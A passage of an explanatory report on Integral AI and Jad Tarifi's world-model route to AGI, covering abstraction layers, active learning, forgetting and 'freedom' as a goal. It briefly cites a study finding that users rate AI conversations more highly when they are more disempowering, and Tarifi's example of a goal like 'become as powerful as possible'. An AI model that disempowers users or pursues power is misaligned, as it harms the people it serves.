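# Integral AI and Jad Tarifi's research program toward artificial general intelligence

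## Who Jad Tarifi is and what Integral AI sets out to do

Integral AI, a company of about 15 people in Tokyo and Silicon Valley, develops artificial intelligence for robots and other automated machines. Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, former Google researchers, founded it in 2021. In December 2025 the company announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model, by which it means a model it can scale up into artificial general intelligence. Tarifi, the chief executive, described the model in the announcement as "still in its infancy".

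Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, human-level ability. Much of the work toward it starts from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers have improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means using more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Tarifi wants to reach AGI through a world model, a learned model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions.

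The December claim drew notice partly because Tarifi had worked on generative AI at Google long before ChatGPT and because his company was small. Nikola Danaylov, who interviews technologists on the podcast Singularity.FM, called it "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived" in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), but added that it might be only the foundation. Almost everything public about the company comes from interviews like that one and its own press releases.

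### From theories of the cortex to a company

Tarifi grew up in wartime Lebanon, a childhood that Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2024), asked about in *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI*. Tarifi concluded from it that AI must act on the physical world, not only the digital one, to matter much. Turchin's podcast episode *What Comes After AGI?* traces his studies from the University of Waterloo to a doctorate at the University of Florida, which Shibu (2025), in *Entrepreneur*, dates to 2012. His dissertation dealt with mathematical theories of intelligence modeled on the brain.

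*Learning Hierarchical Sparse Representations using Iterative Dictionary Learning and Dimension Reduction* (2011) starts from an old proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, repeats one small circuit, the column, as an algorithmic building block. Other researchers had shown that sparse coding, which describes each image with a few elements from a large learned dictionary, accounts for how cells respond in the first stages of vision. Nobody was sure how to extend the method to higher layers, and the paper attempted to do so. The company's present architecture takes up the same problem, with each layer building abstractions out of those below.

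Tarifi then spent about nine years at Google and says he started its first generative AI team in 2013. The label "generative AI" came later. His profile on Qwoted, a site where journalists look for experts, describes the work as "imagination models" and research on learning from limited data. The claim grew from Google's first generative AI team, in the biography that Socrates posted in December 2024, to the world's first, in the one that Danaylov posted a year later. Neither biography cites a publication or a colleague in support.

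Tarifi explained his decision to leave Google to Tim Romero in *How AI startups can compete with the AI giants*, an episode of the podcast Disrupting Japan released on 6 January 2025. Google's researchers had an exciting and scalable architecture in the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. Tarifi thought its reliability and efficiency were limited, and that the earlier work on the neocortex showed a way past both limits. He told Romero that he could have pursued this at Google. But he wanted to use it for robotics, movement and real-time interfaces, which have little to do with search, and a new company could start from "a blank slate". He was more critical of Google in Acronym's *Ex-Google lead Jad Tarifi on avoiding dogmatic AGI*, where he complained of "organizational inertia" and of a company more interested in "political power play" than in its stated ideals.

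Tarifi told Romero that generative AI would not hit a wall and would go on to reach superintelligence. His objection to LLMs was that they needed too many resources. As of January 2025, he said, each further step up from general pre-training (the first, broad stage of training) took ten times more energy and ten times more data, while Integral AI's models were already doing "much better with far less resources". He gave Romero no measurements for that comparison.

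### The magic wand

The company's stated mission is "to give humankind a true magic wand". Tarifi uses the phrase for a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and achieves it in the physical world. *Integral AI Unveils Genesis*, a company announcement from February 2025, uses it to describe Genesis, a platform for AI workers called Universal Operators. These are supposed to write software, run existing machines and eventually design new robots and organise their manufacture with robotic arms and 3D printers.

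If robots can build robots, a factory can produce the equipment for the next factory, and Tarifi's long-term plan is a network of such plants. In the 2025 announcement they are "distributed superfactories" that make custom robots on demand; Turchin calls them "recursive superfactories". By December 2025 the plan was called the Supernet, which Danaylov describes as a global network of AI agents coordinating factories, robots, laboratories, homes and infrastructure. Tarifi gave Bloomberg a more modest version, in which a robot might build a cooking robot, a cleaning robot, or a factory robot that assembles iPhones. He said the next step was for an operator to tell a robot to "make a coffee" and for the robot to teach itself how.

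### What Tarifi means by AGI

Tarifi told Romero that AGI is the ability to learn new, unseen skills safely and efficiently. Safely means without unintended side effects, and efficiently means using no more energy than a human would to learn the same skill.

Tarifi stressed new skills because, he argued, a developer can always produce an existing skill by brute force, by training on enough human data, so a long list of things a model can already do is little evidence of its ability to learn. Romero objected that robots and software can already learn and adapt. Tarifi agreed for a narrow range of skills, but said that other cases fail one of his other two conditions. Feeding a system a great many examples can teach it a wholly unfamiliar skill, but this fails the efficiency condition. Letting a robot try every possible movement until something works fails the safety condition.

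This standard is stricter than the common one in some ways and looser in others. It sets no minimum level of knowledge, so a machine that knew almost nothing would qualify if it learned each new task efficiently and without accidents. An LLM that did the work of many professions by drawing on everything people had written about them might not qualify. The company's announcements use "AGI-capable" in this sense, so the term does not imply a machine that can do the work of many professions.

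Whether a system meets the energy condition depends heavily on what one counts, although this looks like the easiest part of the definition to measure. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a skill that takes a hundred hours to learn uses about 2 kilowatt-hours, or about 10 if one counts the whole body at 100 watts. A single data-centre chip drawing 700 watts would use 2 kilowatt-hours in under three hours and 10 in about fourteen. Those limits are very tight if the energy used to train the underlying model counts toward the total, and much easier to meet if it does not. People also bring years of earlier learning to any new skill. Tarifi's definition does not specify which energy use to include.

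By December 2025 Integral AI had tightened the first condition to require that the system teach itself new skills "without pre-existing datasets or human intervention". That seems to rule out learning by watching a person demonstrate the task, which is how Bloomberg describes the company's longest-running commercial project.

Tarifi's definition of AGI includes the phrase "without human intervention", but it does not require a system to have aims of its own. Romero thought that general intelligence ought to involve some intention, perhaps a machine deciding what to learn. Tarifi answered that AGI is only the ability to solve problems, and compared it to a neocortex without the rest of the brain. In his account, the neocortex works to minimise surprise, while hunger and the other drives come from older parts of the brain and body. He told Romero, "What I'm building is the neocortex", and said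 that anyone who wants drives can add them afterwards.

Tarifi more or less concedes that the separation is less complete than it sounds. A user can give the system a very high-level goal, and it will generate sub-goals, and sub-goals of those, until from the outside it "looks like completely autonomous being". His examples were to find out the truth of the universe and to "become as powerful as possible". The safety of a system with no wants of its own therefore depends on how broad a goal it will accept. Tarifi's remedy is to choose the goal in advance, and he proposes the growth of freedom, in a special sense, for everyone the system affects.

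### Staff, money and customers

The best account of the company's resources is a Bloomberg article of 9 March 2026, *Ex-Google Researcher Seeks to Transform Japan's Robots With AI*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo*. Integral AI then had 15 people and had raised about $5.5 million since its founding. It was seeking about $10 million more to scale up its model and prepare it for public release. Some aggregator sites add the two sums and wrongly report that the company has raised about $15.5 million. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not indicate that the new round has closed.

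The investors' names are less well sourced. SentiSense's *Former Google AI Researcher Spins off AI Robotics Startup in Tokyo*, a machine-written market summary, lists SoftBank's Deepcore, Samsung Next and IT-Farm as the seed investors. Bloomberg's article gives the total but doesn't name the investors, so the list needs to be confirmed with the funds themselves.

Tarifi told Bloomberg that $10 million was enough to develop an algorithm and that the company would seek greater scale after launching its model. The small budget fits the theory, since a method that needs far less data and energy should also need far less money. It also means that nobody has yet tried the method at close to the size of the systems it is supposed to overtake. Danaylov, who had been impressed in December, told Bloomberg that the claims were "extremely bold" and that Integral AI had to invent a new paradigm because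 it could not afford the existing one.

Integral AI has worked since 2021 with the car-parts maker Denso, helping industrial robots learn new skills from demonstrations. Tarifi told Romero that the partner was Denso Wave, the group's robotics company, and mentioned Honda as another collaborator. The Genesis announcement also lists a demonstration project for Honda's research and development arm. In March 2026 The Star reported that Integral AI was "holding initial discussions" with Toyota, Sony, Honda, Nissan and Mitsui Chemicals to pitch its ideas for manufacturing. Honda is therefore a prospect for new business as well as the subject of an earlier project. There is no public evidence of anything beyond talks with the other four. The published accounts of the Denso and Honda work give neither a contract value nor the number of robots running the company's models in regular production.

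### Why Japan, and why robotics startups fail

Tarifi's case for Tokyo is that Silicon Valley leads in AI and Japan in robots, and that a company present in both can combine them. He told Romero that Japan accounts for about half of the world's industrial robot production. The Star cites a lower figure from the International Federation of Robotics, which estimates that Japanese companies deliver 29% of global supply. The two figures may differ in year or in what they count, but the 29% is safer to use because it comes from a statistical body. Tarifi's argument still holds at the lower figure, since Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Mitsubishi Electric are all within reach of a Tokyo office, and he considers Japan "not strong in AI and compute".

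Tarifi was also attracted by the engineers he could hire. He told Romero that other employers overlook a pool of good young engineers, mainly because of the language barrier, and that a newcomer needs three to six months to get comfortable working in English. In the Bay Area, by contrast, salaries are high and people leave soon after a company has trained them. He said Integral AI can hire juniors because it is "not a research lab" and has little need for senior scientists to explore different ideas. This is surprising for a company that wants to replace the dominant architecture in AI, and it suggests that Tarifi considers the main scientific questions answered and the remaining work to be engineering.

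Romero asked Tarifi why almost all robotics startups fail. He gave four reasons. First, a startup that makes, say, a picking system depends on one company for the arm and another for installation, so nobody controls the whole product or can improve it quickly. Second, a phone factory in China can hire a worker for $10,000 a year, which is less than the metal in a robot costs. Third, sales are very slow. Tarifi recalled asking big Japanese companies that were planning a factory when production would begin, and hearing "2032". Fourth, until recently, a team of engineers had to design a separate solution for every use.

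Tarifi expects general models to remove this last obstacle, because one system would handle many tasks and, with a little practice, many kinds of robot body. If he is right, engineering costs will fall sharply, but the hardware will cost the same and a factory due in 2032 will not open any sooner. Integral AI is also selling within the structure that Tarifi blames for the failures, between a robot maker and a large manufacturer. A better model will help with these problems only if it is good enough to make customers change their plans.

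The robots are also part of the company's plan to stay ahead of competitors. Tarifi told Romero that a startup has little hope if it just trains another transformer, and that even a new architecture is only a head start, since "everything can be copied eventually". A lasting advantage would come from a model that is already deployed in many places and keeps learning from what it encounters there, because a latecomer could not catch up using public data. This requires many robots in the field and a solution to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's loss of earlier skills when it trains on new data. The company claimed in the same interview to have solved that problem.

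Tarifi is also starting a second company. *Jad Tarifi*, a speaker's biography from the International Research Center for Neurointelligence at the University of Tokyo, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Superintelligence Foundry, which he is "currently launching" as his next venture, and still lists him as chief executive of Integral AI. The biography does not describe what the Foundry will do or explain how the two companies will divide staff, money or technology, so it is too early to tell whether the Foundry will carry on Integral AI's program or compete with it for Tarifi's time.

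## How the model is meant to learn layers of abstraction

Integral AI calls its world model the Universal Simulator. A robot that can already predict how objects behave should need only a little practice to learn a new skill, so most of the promised savings in data and energy depend on the world model. *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* describes Universal Simulators as a new kind of foundation model (a large model that serves as the base for many tasks) that combines sensory data from complex environments and handles long tasks through "breakthroughs in abstraction learning and scalable reasoning". The company has not published the algorithm.

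### From pixels to concepts

Tarifi told Romero that the design roughly follows the neocortex. The lowest layer takes in sensory data, such as camera images, and compresses it into abstractions, which are descriptions that keep what matters across many cases and drop the detail. The next layer compresses those descriptions, rather than the raw data, into "abstractions of abstractions", and each higher layer does the same with the output of the layer below it.

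The following toy example illustrates the general idea and is not Integral AI's own method. Suppose the bottom layer processes an image four pixels at a time and has learned a handful of patterns, including "evenly bright", (1, 1, 1, 1), and "bright on the left, dark on the right", (1, 1, −1, −1). A patch with brightness values (9, 9, 1, 1) equals five times the first pattern plus four times the second, so the layer can describe four pixels with two numbers. The patch just below it, (8, 8, 0, 0), equals four times the first pattern plus four times the second. The second layer receives these numbers instead of the pixels. Both patches have a left-right contrast of strength 4, and the second layer can describe the two contrasts with a single pattern, a vertical edge. A third layer could combine edges into the outline of a cup, and a fourth could group cups, bowls and jugs as containers.

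The edge has the same strength in both patches, although one is brighter. If the second layer drops the overall brightness, its description of a cup will hold in a dim room as well as a bright one, and whatever the robot learns about cups in one room will apply in the other. But a faint sheen that shows the cup is wet may disappear along with the brightness, and a robot hand needs that information. The hard part of learning abstractions is deciding what to drop before knowing what the task will be. Tarifi says the model forms its concepts without supervision, meaning nobody labels the data, but he has not explained what rule it uses to choose what to drop.

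Ordinary image-recognition networks also have layers, and their lower layers tend to respond to edges while their higher ones respond to parts of objects. Tarifi told Romero that his system differs from the usual LLM but can use transformers, or diffusion models (which generate an image by removing noise in small steps), "as building blocks within that overall architecture". His claim to novelty is therefore about how the parts fit together, with the abstractions explicitly built into the design. To test this claim, an outsider would have to compare the full system with the same building blocks connected in the ordinary way, because the blocks alone might produce good results.

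### Using the layers to reason

The stack of layers becomes a world model when it can predict. Tarifi told the newsletter Acronym that a world model is "literally the lens by which we see the world", and Acronym described the company's aim as predicting future states of the world under various conditions. He explained how a machine would reason with such a model more fully in *Jad Tarifi, Integral AI CEO and former Google Research team lead*, an interview with Turchin for AI and the Future of Work from about 2023. The base model takes partial information about a situation and returns likely next events. To reason, the system picks one of these possibilities, uses the model to predict what would follow, and repeats this step to see where the path leads.

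Tarifi expects the loop to be the easy part. He argued that computers have always been good at search and logical deduction but bad at the messy guesswork that people do without effort. He used Turchin's example of a toddler and a hot stove. After one burn, the child learns to avoid stoves in general, and other things that feel hot up close, because the child already has a rich model of the world to fit the experience into. A machine without such a model would have to touch each hot surface to learn to avoid it.

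The abstractions keep the loop short. Suppose a robot considers ten possible movements each second and wants to look five seconds ahead. Simulating all 100,000 possible sequences as video would produce about 31 hours of footage, even with shared beginnings counted only once. If the robot can instead choose among five larger actions, such as "pick up the cup" or "open the tap", and looks three actions ahead, there are only 125 sequences, and they cover a much longer stretch of time. Practical planning programs avoid exploring most of the bad branches, but planning in larger units still helps.

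Danaylov says the system has the further benefit of compressing knowledge into deep concepts and that it "re-derives understanding when needed". For example, the model would store the principle that liquids run downhill and work out from it how a particular spill would flow. This is a podcast host's summary, and it doesn't explain how the model would detect a mistaken derivation.

The formal announcements do not fill in the details. In December 2025 Integral AI said the model "grows, abstracts, plans, and acts as a unified system", without specifying what grows. CSAuthors, a bibliography site, lists four papers under Tarifi's name from 2024 to 2026. Three are about LLMs and one is about designing robots for easy assembly, and none appears from its title to describe the Universal Simulator. The focus on LLMs is surprising because Tarifi told Turchin in the earlier interview that he would "concede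 that world" to other companies. Tarifi's speaker biography in Stanford University's *Building the Pathway from Agentive AI to AGI* (2025) credits his four-volume Freedom Series with "detailing the technical path to building AGI", so the books may contain more.

The 2011 paper on sparse coding is weak evidence about the present design. Its first author is listed as Mohamad Tarifi. His University of Florida affiliation and later job at Google fit Jad Tarifi's career, but Stanford's biography does not identify them as the same person. Nothing public shows that Integral AI's model uses the paper's algorithm.

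### The assumptions that should save data

Tarifi's argument for efficiency starts from the idea that every architecture contains assumptions about the world. In AI and the Future of Work, he named three that he builds into his own. The world is modular, so a model can learn about cups and taps separately and combine the results. It is hierarchical, meaning that large things consist of smaller things that recur elsewhere. It is also sparse, meaning that only a few of the things that could happen at a given moment do happen.

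The assumption of modularity lets a network reuse what it has learned about one object in new scenes. Hierarchy lets a higher layer learn from a few descriptions instead of millions of pixels. Sparsity saves energy by letting a network activate only a small part of itself at a time. Tarifi complained that current models use too many parameters and activate all of them constantly, though some large models already activate only a fraction of theirs for each word. A transformer lets each new piece of text draw on everything that came before and has few other assumptions built in. Tarifi called it "just the simplest possible thing you can think of", but praised the engineering that makes it work.

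When Turchin asked about a model with 175 billion parameters, Tarifi said that his approach could compress it about tenfold "with similar performance". He did not name a specific model or test. A tenfold reduction was less remarkable than it sounds, because Meta announced in February 2023 that LLaMA-13B, a fairly ordinary transformer with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta achieved this largely by training a smaller network on more text. A small model that matches a large one is therefore evidence for a better architecture only if it did not need extra data.

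Tarifi also compared machines with people, saying that a human learns from perhaps 15 years of video, while YouTube holds about 15,000 years of it. The YouTube figure is far too low, since users upload around 500 hours a minute, or roughly 30,000 years' worth every year, but correcting it would only widen the gap. A bigger problem is that the amount of video on YouTube is not the amount any model has trained on. Tarifi also said in the same interview that people start with expectations learned "across evolutionary history", and a fair comparison would have to count those. His proposal could be read as an attempt to design into a model some of what evolution supplied to the brain, though it is unclear whether modularity, hierarchy and sparsity supply enough of it.

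### Why vision needs more structure than text

Tarifi grants that LLMs have done very well with few assumptions, and he thinks this is because people have already done most of the work of compressing the information in language. The word "cup" is an abstraction that covers every cup, and a sentence about a cup leaves out the light, the angle and the pattern on the china. He told Romero that language is compressed enough that "you can get away with a very inefficient algorithm".

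Visual data comes with no such help. One frame of 720p video has 921,600 pixels, each with three colour values, so video at 24 frames a second contains about 66 million numbers per second. At a normal pace, a person reads about four words in that time. Most of these numbers are redundant, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames look much alike, but a network that isn't built to assume this has to learn it from examples. Tarifi pointed out that about 40% of the human neocortex specialises in vision.

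He expects the brute-force approach to fail when a system must combine three or more kinds of data, especially where little combined data exists. A robot, for example, has to connect camera images with touch readings from its hand and the positions of its joints, and nobody has collected such recordings on the scale of the internet.

Image recognition provides good evidence for both sides of this argument. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, compared transformers with convolutional networks, an older design that assumes nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. With about a million training images, the transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With up to 300 million, they caught up and moved ahead. The built-in assumptions helped only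 when data was scarce.

If the same pattern holds for world models, Tarifi's design should do best in areas like touch and industrial assembly, where data is expensive, and should lose its advantage on ordinary video. That would still be enough for a robotics business, but it would be a weaker basis for replacing today's architectures in general. Even in robotics, the advantage could shrink as companies with large robot fleets collect more data.

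### The slope of scaling

Tarifi's case against relying on scale is that each further step in pre-training costs ten times as much as the last. He told Romero in January 2025 that the important quantity was "the slope of your scaling exponential", and said his company's models had the better slope.

A better slope saves more with every step, unlike a one-time saving. If each step multiplies the transformer's cost by ten, three steps multiply it by 1,000 and six by a million. If a better architecture multiplied the cost by only five per step, three steps would multiply it by 125, an eightfold saving over the transformer, and six would multiply it by 15,625, a 64-fold saving. The advantage would grow without limit as steps were added. A flat tenfold saving is worth exactly one step at any size, and a richer competitor can cancel it by spending ten times more.

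The tenfold compression that Tarifi described to Turchin is a constant-factor saving. To demonstrate a better scaling slope, Integral AI would have to train its model and transformers at several sizes on the same data and show that the gap widens as the models grow. Neither the Genesis announcement nor the one in December 2025 includes such a series, and training the largest models would be expensive for a company that has raised $5.5 million. Small experiments can mislead because an architecture may do well at small sizes and then improve more slowly than its rival.

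Romero raised a different objection to scaling. Even if developers could find ten times more computing power, there might not be ten times more good data. Tarifi saw three ways around this. Developers could use more video, sound and privately held data, but these would also run out. They could pay people to create data, but he thought this would not scale, and it troubled him that much of this work goes to underpaid people in poor countries. He thought the most promising way was to let models reason for longer when answering a question and then train on the results.

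He explained this through chess. A beginner has to think about every move. With experience, good moves come to mind at once, and the player can spend the effort on longer plans. Similarly, a model can work out an answer slowly, train on that reasoning until it can produce the answer quickly, and use the improved intuition to reason further. The method works best where answers can be checked reliably, as in chess and much of mathematics. Otherwise the model may train on its own mistakes.

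### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

Progress since then has partly tested Tarifi's argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. This is close to learning unseen skills, the ability Tarifi puts at the centre of AGI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%.

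Eight months later the results were very different. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported ARC Prize's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

These results fit Tarifi's forecast to Romero that generative AI would not hit a wall. He had also singled out reasoning at the time of use. GPT-6.2 Astra is a reasoning model, but its scores do not show how much of the gain came from reasoning rather than from other changes in training. The difference of almost 30 points between the two setups suggests that test setup also matters a good deal.

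The results are harder to reconcile with how Integral AI markets its model. In December 2025 the company called it "a fundamental leap beyond the limits of current AI technologies" because it could learn new skills by itself. That contrast might still have seemed fair a few months later, when every frontier model scored below 1% on a test of this ability. By November a model from a large laboratory had a perfect score on the setup adapted for it, without Integral AI's architecture. Inability to handle unfamiliar tasks is therefore no longer a good argument against the mainstream approach, at least for puzzles on a screen.

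OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not refute the argument about efficiency, because they do not account for the data and energy used to train the model. Without those figures, the scores cannot show whether Tarifi is right about the slope. The puzzles also use simple coloured grids, which are closer to text than to a camera's view of a kitchen, so they provide little evidence about whether vision needs more structure. A good score from a small Integral AI model, with the training energy stated, would have been strong evidence for the company's case, but its December announcement reported no benchmark scores.

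### Genie 3 and the limits of predicting video

Among other companies' world models, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 comes closest to the approach that Tarifi considers insufficient. *Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer, 2025) describes a model that turns a single text prompt into a world that a user can move around in. The model produces video at 720p and 24 frames a second, responds in real time and keeps the world consistent for several minutes. The user can also type in a change while it is running to see what would follow. Ball and Spencer want to use such worlds to train AI agents and, like Tarifi, regard world models as a step toward AGI.

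Tarifi's objection appears in the notes to Turchin's August 2025 episode, which list "why video prediction alone isn't enough for robust, reliable reasoning" as a topic. The notes do not give his reasons, but the rest of his account suggests them. In the earlier interview, he said his team at Google had generated images and short videos only as a "proxy" for understanding, a concrete way to measure it. A model can get better at the proxy without getting better at understanding, because it can produce a convincing picture of a falling cup without getting the cup's weight right.

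World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes Genie 3 as a renderer, a model that outputs pixels for people to look at and does not explicitly represent three-dimensional structure. A simulator outputs the state of the world in a form that programs can compute with. World Labs competes with Google, but it also classes its own model, RTFM, as a renderer, which makes the criticism more credible. By this classification, the Universal Simulator would count as a simulator only if its output were more like a list of objects, positions and forces than a film.

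Genie 3 is a stronger rival than the phrase "video prediction" suggests, however. It responds to actions, which ordinary video prediction does not, and Ball and Spencer say it can model water and lighting. The network may represent depth internally even though it has no explicit three-dimensional map, but a robot could not easily access that information. A planner that needs to know whether a cup is 30 or 40 centimetres away can read the distance directly from a simulator's output. With Genie, it would need a second model to estimate the distance from the pictures, and any error in the pictures would carry over into the plan.

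Layers alone do not let a model recover information that is missing from its input. Two sealed cartons can look identical even if one is empty and the other is full of tiles. Compressing an image of a carton cannot recover its weight, so a robot has to push the carton to find out whether it is heavy.

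## How the system is meant to learn by acting, and toward what goal

In what Tarifi calls active learning, a system chooses an action, observes the result and trains on it, for example by pushing a carton to find out its weight. The term usually has a narrower meaning in machine learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label for it. Tarifi told Romero in January 2025 that active learning was "the key to achieving AGI". He said Integral AI already had simple versions and would release a much more general one within weeks. By December the company was calling it interactive learning.

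### From a question to new weights

Tarifi gave the example of a request to invent a new drug. The system would combine molecules, run experiments, update its theory of how the drug works and experiment again, "almost like automating the scientific process". Danaylov adds planning before the action and a phase called "dreaming" after it. The example below follows Tarifi's and Danaylov's steps, with chemistry added only for illustration. Suppose the request is for a drug that blocks an enzyme bacteria need.

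1. The system turns the request into a question that an experiment can answer, such as which of eight molecules sticks to the enzyme.
2. It uses the world model to predict the result of each experiment it could run, and picks one.
3. A laboratory robot carries out the experiment.
4. The system records the result beside its prediction.
5. It retrains on the difference, which changes the world model's weights (its parameters), and goes back to the first step with a better question.
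6. From time to time it "dreams", which Danaylov explains only as consolidating memories.

The learner needs less data because it can choose its experiments. If exactly one of the eight molecules works, testing them one at a time can take seven tests. Testing a mixture of four shows which half contains the working molecule, and repeating this on the remaining candidates identifies it in three tests, as long as the molecules do not interfere with each other. A fixed dataset cannot adapt to what the learner still needs to know.

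However, the loop can't run faster than its slowest step. Cells take days to grow and a trial in patients takes years, no matter how good the planning is. The loop also conflicts with Tarifi's requirement that learning be safe. The most informative experiments are the ones whose results the world model can't predict, so its safety estimates are least reliable for them. Drug developers handle this by starting with tiny doses, and a robot could start with a gentle push, but such caution slows the learning.

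Tarifi doesn't expect a robot to learn everything this way. He told Romero that people learn a lot by watching others, and compared a robot's practice with a new body to "stretching out before you go to the gym". In that account, a robot builds most of its world model by observing and acts to learn what it couldn't learn from observation.

"Dreaming" may be a new name for generative replay, an established technique in which a model generates imitations of its old training data and mixes them with new data. The risk that a model will train on its own mistakes applies here too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses "model collapse" for the decline of generative models trained on their own output. Fresh laboratory results in every round should limit that decline, because they come from outside the model.

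Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), would rely even more on real experience. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

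Other developers are already running parts of Tarifi's loop. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an Induction Labs model trained on experience it had discovered for itself beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built a simple AI scientist called Albert that forms hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results in virtual worlds. The worlds have invented laws of nature, so a model cannot just recall the answers. ARIA found that frontier models had improved sharply at this work over six months, though more in some worlds than in others.

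An ordinary LLM can propose an experiment and learn from the result while it works on a problem. But its weights normally stay fixed after release, so it loses what it has learned unless an outside memory stores it. Tarifi wants the weights themselves to keep changing, which makes forgetting a central problem.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In a hypothetical example, a tiny network sets a robot's grip force by adding two weights, one that applies to all cups and one that applies only to metal cups. Both weights equal 5, so the robot grips a metal cup with the correct force of 10 newtons. The network then trains only on paper cups, which need 2 newtons. The metal weight plays no part in these examples, so training lowers the shared weight from 5 to 2. The robot now handles paper cups correctly, but it grips metal ones with 2 + 5 = 7 newtons and drops them. Weights of 2 and 8 would have worked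 for both kinds, so the network had room for both skills, but training only on paper cups could not raise the metal weight to 8.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the classical remedies into four families. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, and replaying a few metal cups would push the metal weight up to 8. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but if it held the shared weight at 5, the robot would keep its old skill and crush every paper cup. A third family limits updates to directions that interfere little with earlier tasks, and a fourth gives new tasks their own part of the network. Researchers call the conflict between keeping old skills and learning new ones the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

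In January 2025, Tarifi claimed that Integral AI had solved this problem "in a clever way", without giving details. Danaylov repeated the claim that December. But in March 2026, The Star wrote that Tarifi's goal was a model that takes in new information without accidentally deleting the old. The reporter may have worded this loosely, or the solution may have worked only at a small scale. The company has not published a method or a test that would settle the matter.

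Published research suggests how useful a full solution to forgetting would be. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, models trained on bare repetitions answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. Models trained on varied examples, including questions and consequences, answered 46% correctly. The improvement depended on how the later facts were worded, with no clear effect from the wording of the earlier fact. Many of the lost facts had left traces in the weights, which suggests that some forgetting is a failure to use knowledge that is still there.

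Progress since then has been partial. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) reduced forgetting in language models by 39.4% to 67.9% by slightly changing the training procedure, without using old data. Developers who keep their old data can do better. Hou and colleagues describe a training recipe that reuses a little old data, which let a 10-billion-parameter model learn from new text with almost no forgetting. "Solved" could therefore mean different things depending on how many skills the model learned in sequence, how much old data it reused and how much it still forgot.

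One result does favour learning by acting. O'Neill and colleagues found that models kept 27% to 31% accuracy on earlier facts when they trained on their own attempts with a teacher's guidance, compared with 13% when they trained on answers the teacher had written in advance. A robot that learns by acting also trains on its own attempts, but nobody knows whether the effect carries over from facts to physical skills.

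### What would make the system act

Tarifi explains both perception and action as ways of minimising surprise. Information theory measures surprise by how improbable an event seemed beforehand. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits. Suppose a robot expects a cup on the shelf and sees it on the table. It can remove the mismatch by changing its model to put the cup on the table, which is perception, or by moving the cup to the shelf, which is action.

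The account closely follows the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. In Friston's version, an organism cannot calculate surprise directly, so it minimises free energy, which it can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprise. Tarifi gave Romero a slightly different version, in which a system cannot minimise free energy directly because it cannot predict the future, so it must instead reduce the difference between its model and the world.

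Critics of Friston point out that an agent could avoid almost all surprise by sitting in a dark room. Tarifi replies that for animals, hunger is itself "very surprising", but his AGI would have no hunger or other built-in drives. It might still experiment if it tried to minimize surprise over a long enough period, since a test today can prevent many wrong predictions later. Otherwise its goal has to come from outside, either from a user's request or from the standing aim Tarifi wants to give it.

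### Freedom as the standing aim

Tarifi calls this aim freedom, meaning agency rather than the absence of constraints. An agent perceives, decides and acts, and if it has a body it must also maintain itself. Freedom takes each of these abilities to its limit, which gives infinite knowledge, benevolent decisions, infinite power and infinite vitality. Each part strengthens the others. The Open Library entry for Tarifi's book *The Rise of Superintelligence* (2024) describes the result as an "ideal state of infinite agency". In practice, freedom is a direction to move in, and the AI should pursue it for everyone.

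According to Danaylov, the system would simulate possible futures and choose actions that increase people's ability to know, choose, act and renew themselves. These aims can conflict. If a student asks for an essay, writing it would help the student get something done today, while teaching the subject would add more to the student's knowledge. To choose between them, the system needs to know how much weight to give knowledge relative to the immediate ability to act. Tarifi does not specify this in his interviews.

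*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people rated conversations with AI assistants more highly when those conversations had more potential to disempower them, although severe cases were rare. A system trained to please its users could therefore make them less capable, which is a good reason to look for a measure like Tarifi's instead of relying on user approval.

Tarifi also uses evolution to argue for freedom, saying that freer systems tend to survive. Romero objected that mass extinctions killed the complex dinosaurs and spared the phytoplankton. The example is imperfect, since many kinds of plankton died out with the dinosaurs, but Tarifi accepted the point and replied that one must define freedom over several timescales. This answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test, because one can always say that whatever survived was freer over the timescale that mattered. Romero had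 made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest". Even if evolution were proven to favor freer systems, that would not show that people ought to want more freedom.

### Putting a number on agency

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, offers a useful comparison. It is not Tarifi's formula. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry about the state that follows:

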